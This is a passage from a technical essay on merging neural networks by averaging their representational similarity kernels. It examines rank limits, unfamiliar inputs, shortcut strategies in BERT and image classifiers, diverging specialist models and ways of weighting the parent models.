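where s is the number of independent patterns across the inputs that both networks can produce by combining neurons. If both ranks are 512 and s is 400, the average has rank 624, and a student with 512 neurons cannot match it exactly. Small differences between real networks would push s towards zero, so almost every average has too high a rank. What matters is how much the student loses by keeping only the 512 strongest directions.

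The loss can be small by the usual measure and still defeat the purpose of merging. Suppose two networks have two neurons each. Both respond strongly to a pattern u, which separates animals from vehicles. Network A also responds weakly to v, which separates cats from dogs, and network B to w, which separates vans from lorries. If the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1 and mean 0, the kernels might be

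K_A = 9uuᵀ + vvᵀ and K_B = 9uuᵀ + wwᵀ

and their average is 9uuᵀ + ½vvᵀ + ½wwᵀ. This has rank three, so a student with two neurons must drop something. If it drops w, its CKA with the average is still 0.998, although it has lost the only thing B could add. Network A scores 0.997 without any merging.

Small batches also hide a shortage of neurons. A kernel computed on 256 inputs has rank at most 256, so a student with 512 neurons has enough to match any one batch exactly. The shortage shows up only over larger sets of inputs.

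A wider student removes this limit but makes the model larger. Matching neighbours instead of whole kernels, as Wang and colleagues do, should also help. With several photographs of each vehicle, a student that dropped w would mix vans and lorries in its lists of neighbours, and the neighbour loss would penalise this much more than CKA does. But the student still needs a full round of training. *Foldable SuperNets* points out that distillation uses data inefficiently because it ignores the parents' weights, and learning from a kernel ignores them too.

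### Inputs outside the table

Suppose every picture in a collection shows either a ripe banana or a lime. Network A has one neuron, which outputs 1 for long fruit and −1 for round fruit. Network B also has one neuron, which outputs 1 for yellow fruit and −1 for green fruit. The two networks have identical kernels on these pictures, so the average kernel is the same as both. A student network can match the average kernel perfectly by using either shape or colour.

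An unripe banana is long and green. Network A groups it with the ripe bananas, and network B groups it with the limes. The average of their kernels gives it a similarity of 0 to both groups. A student trained without pictures of unripe bananas could produce any of these three results.

Real networks also agree less on unfamiliar inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) reports that when a tenth of the test inputs were altered, models that differed only in their random initialization represented those inputs less similarly than the rest. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 language models with 1 to 72 billion weights on four collections of text. CKA similarity scores from school mathematics problems agreed relatively poorly with scores from Wikipedia text, so a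 pair of models could look suitable for merging on one collection but not on the other.

According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), models that are similar on inputs like their training data also tend to be similar on other inputs, though how strongly depends on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) cites evidence that using only part of a dataset can change the similarity scores without changing the ranking of model pairs. A stable ranking is useful for choosing which models to merge, but less useful for training the student, which depends on the similarities themselves.

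The obvious remedy is to compute the kernels on a broad range of inputs, which is fairly easy because the inputs need no labels. Including one unripe banana would show that A and B disagree, though not which is right. Inputs unlike anything the parents trained on may add little, since the parents' similarities for those inputs could be arbitrary.

Weight averaging has a milder version of the same weakness, because a loss barrier also depends on the data used to measure it. The merged Pythia models had a low barrier on Wikipedia text but did poorly on other tests. Still, averaging the weights determines what the merged network does on every input, so anyone can test it. Two students that match the same average kernel equally well can behave differently on other inputs.

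### One kernel, different answers

If the weights of a classifier's "cat" and "dog" outputs are swapped, it labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but the kernels of its hidden layers don't change. The kernel of its final scores doesn't change either, because swapping the same two entries in every score vector preserves all the dot products. Matching kernels therefore can't teach a student which group is called "cat", although one labelled example might be enough if the groups are distinct.

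In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how loosely a network's representations are tied to its function, mainly in linear networks with one hidden layer. As inside an attention head, any invertible matrix can transform the activations without changing the output if the next weights absorb its inverse. The hidden layer can also represent irrelevant parts of the input, so networks that compute the same function can have almost any kernel. They also proved that the hidden activations of such a network on its training data give no information about its error on a second dataset.

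Non-linear networks have much of this freedom too. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues adjusted the hidden activations for 1,024 images so that a plot of them formed a picture of two elephants. This did not change the network's predicted class for any training image.

Networks can do this, but ordinary training may avoid most of it. Braun and colleagues showed that when random noise is added to the weights of a linear network, the expected loss rises with the squared size of the hidden activations plus the squared size of the output weights. All the solutions that minimise this sum have the same kernel, which depends only on the training data. Training that favours small weights should therefore bring kernels closer to the structure of the task, which is consistent with the effect of weight decay on the linear autoencoders.

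*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the best theoretical reply. It treats representational similarity as agreement on one demanding task, reconstructing the whole input. Two representations that agree fully on this task also agree on every task whose answer the input determines. The swapped classifier does not contradict this, because the guarantee is about the information available to a suitable readout, not whether an existing readout can use it.

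Real models agree only partially, however, and representational similarity can then be a poor predictor of behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that, on measures that compare whole sets of representations, ImageNet models had more similar representations for pictures on which their predictions differed than for pictures on which their predictions agreed.

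Matching several layers instead of one would constrain the student more, because the layers in between would have to map one matched representation to the next. It would still not determine the final readout. Learning the readout requires labels or the parents' outputs, and using the outputs would make the method partly ordinary distillation.

### Equal accuracy, different strategies

Networks can also reach the same accuracy for different reasons. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined copies of the language model BERT trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from one checkpoint and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*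 (2023) recounts that 100 such models had nearly identical accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts.

For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words accepts both.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on the shared-word part of HANS and measured the loss along the lines between them. Models within each group were well connected, but large barriers separated the groups. These barriers appeared on ordinary MNLI examples, where both groups do well.

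The researchers sorted the models into basins using the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models, and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A paraphrase task also produced clusters with different strategies, but on a test of grammaticality, models outside the main cluster were extremely rare.

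More training did not generally bring the clusters together. On the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary moved into the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Weight matching found no useful reordering of the neurons, so their order probably did not cause the separation.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, created such differences deliberately. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position gave away the class, and trained one ResNet-18 with the boxes and another without. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' loss unaffected. Moving the box to a random place ruined the accuracy of only the model trained with boxes, so these two models were not mechanistically similar. A curved path of low loss connected them, but a straight one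 did not, even after activation matching.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no straight path connects two solutions, after allowing for symmetries, the solutions must use different mechanisms. Its method for removing shortcuts, connectivity-based fine-tuning, relies on this conjecture. The method trains a network on clean images, which lack the boxes that act as the shortcut, while raising the loss along the line back to the old weights. It also pulls each class's average representation on images with boxes towards its average on images without them. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its images.

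| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, different image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box even when the image showed something else. Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated this.

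The conjecture does not work in reverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that two networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues note that any two solutions of a system of linear equations can be averaged, whatever they rely on, and wide networks that run side by side without interfering are another exception. The experiments used BERT and small image classifiers, so they do not show how often today's language models split into such clusters.

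In weight space, a barrier between two models can indicate that they use different strategies. Kernel averaging loses this signal because there is never a training barrier between kernels. The average of the shape network's and the colour network's kernels contains both features, and a readout trained on ripe fruit could rely on either. Merging a model that uses a shortcut with one that doesn't may therefore produce a model that uses the shortcut, and high accuracy on ordinary test data would not reveal it. Detecting it requires inputs that separate the strategies, such as those in HANS.

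### Specialists that drift apart

Differences between models also grow as they specialise. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of a small GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code, changing only the feed-forward blocks. They then averaged the outputs of these blocks at every layer and tested the merged model on problems that required both skills. As fine-tuning continued, each specialist kept improving at its own subject, but the CKA similarity between their representations fell. The merged model's loss fell quickly at first, then slowly rose.

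Falling similarity is therefore not harmful in itself. The models had to diverge somewhat before either had anything to contribute. The result also does not show that lower similarity caused the later rise, because both came with longer training. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning should have kept the specialists compatible, but it did not improve the merged model.

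Pari and colleagues got better results by letting the mixture vary from token to token. For a token with vector x, a small trained router computes

y = r_A E_A(x) + r_B E_B(x)

where E_A and E_B are the two models' feed-forward blocks, and the shares r_A and r_B add up to 1. A number might draw mostly on the mathematics model and a bracket mostly on the code model. Letting the router also use blocks from neighbouring layers lowered the loss further, but the gains soon levelled off. Layers far apart in depth had dissimilar representations, which may be why.

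Even the best routing did worse than fine-tuning the original GPT-2 on the target task. The loss was 1.17 with routing and 1.04 with fine-tuning on problems that combined mathematics and code. It was 1.36 with routing and 1.01 with fine-tuning on one of two tests with a pair of coding models. Routing also keeps both models' blocks, so the merged model is larger than either original model. Pari and colleagues conclude that specialist models should exchange information through a common medium such as text instead of their activations.

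Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found a related pattern in larger models. They used five methods to merge models fine-tuned from a common checkpoint on eight language tasks. Performance on some tasks fell under every method. With plain averaging, for example, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the merged model seems to have given reversed or badly formatted answers, not just lost information.

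For 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B models, the damage from merging correlated significantly with the distance between the two models' final hidden states under four of the five methods. It did not correlate significantly with any of four measures of conflict between the weights. However, the 28 pairs came from only eight models, two of which accounted for most of the large distances. In a more direct test, Cao and colleagues replaced the least compatible task in another group of eight. The worst performance loss on any task fell from 71% to 18% or 19%, although the task they removed may simply have been fragile.

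The paper also derives a limit on how well a merged model can preserve its parents' hidden states. If two parents are a distance Δ apart, no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both, so the larger squared error is at least Δ²/4. (The paper's introduction gives a higher minimum, but that value is an upper bound in its theorem.) The same reasoning applies to kernels, since the average of two kernels is also halfway between them. But the limit concerns distance from the parents, not accuracy, and moving away from a parent is an improvement if the parent was wrong.

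Weight averaging also becomes less accurate as fine-tuning moves the models apart. *M-Loss* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference between averaging before and after a non-linear step. If a neuron's input normally ranges from −k to k, and fine-tuning shifts it by a random amount of typical size σ in each model, the expected discrepancy is proportional to σ²/k, so doubling the drift quadruples it. The estimate assumes that σ is much smaller than k, so it holds best for models that have barely separated. Kernel averaging avoids this error because it combines finished representations instead of averaging inside the network, but the specialists still differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

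### Unequal parents

Unequal weights can limit the damage a poor model does. In the earlier example, where the animal model sorted vehicles by colour, the equal average put a van closer to a lorry than to another van. With a weight of ¾ on the vehicle model and ¼ on the animal model, the squared distance is 2.25 between the two vans and 3.25 between the van and the lorry, so the vans are correctly closer to each other. Any weight above ⅝ on the vehicle model gives this order.

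CKA gives a simple rule for when a weaker model helps at all. Suppose kernels A and B, scaled to the same length, have CKAs of a and b with an ideal kernel and c with each other. Adding a little of B to A raises the CKA with the ideal only if

b > a × c

If a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and c is 0.5, then b is below ac (0.45), and adding any share of B lowers the score. If c is only 0.2, B contributes something new, and the best mixture is about 88% A. That mixture scores 0.91, compared with 0.90 for A alone and 0.77 for the equal average, so in cases like this weighting mainly prevents the damage that equal averaging would do.

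One weight per model may also be too crude, since the vehicle model should get more weight on vehicles and the animal model more on animals. One can instead multiply model A's activations by √w_A(x), where w_A(x) is its weight for input x, do the same for B, and concatenate the results, which always gives a valid kernel. However, the weights then help separate vehicles from animals, because inputs that rely on different models have few active features in common. Some of what the student appears to know could therefore come from whoever chose the weights, much as leaked class information seems to have raised the accuracy in *From Charts to Atlas*.

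The harder problem is choosing the mixing weights without knowing the ideal kernel. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief et al., 2024) surveys the options for weight averaging. Federated averaging weights each model by its share of the training data, which would work equally well for kernels. Fisher averaging weights each parameter by how strongly the model's predictions depend on it, but a kernel has no individual parameters to rank. AdaMerging learns its mixture from unlabelled data by making the merged model's predictions as confident as possible. A kernel would need a readout to use this method, and maximizing confidence can favour a model that is confidently wrong.

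*RECALL* (2025) sets a separate weight for each layer according to how similar the models' representations are. This would be easy to apply to kernels, but similarity only measures agreement, so two models that share a mistake could outweigh a better one.

Accuracy on held-out labelled data is a safer guide. In weight space, each trial requires only averaging the weights and testing the result, whereas each new mixture of kernels could require training a new student. It would take less compute to fit a linear readout directly to each candidate kernel, compare the readouts' accuracy on held-out inputs, and train a student only on the best kernel.
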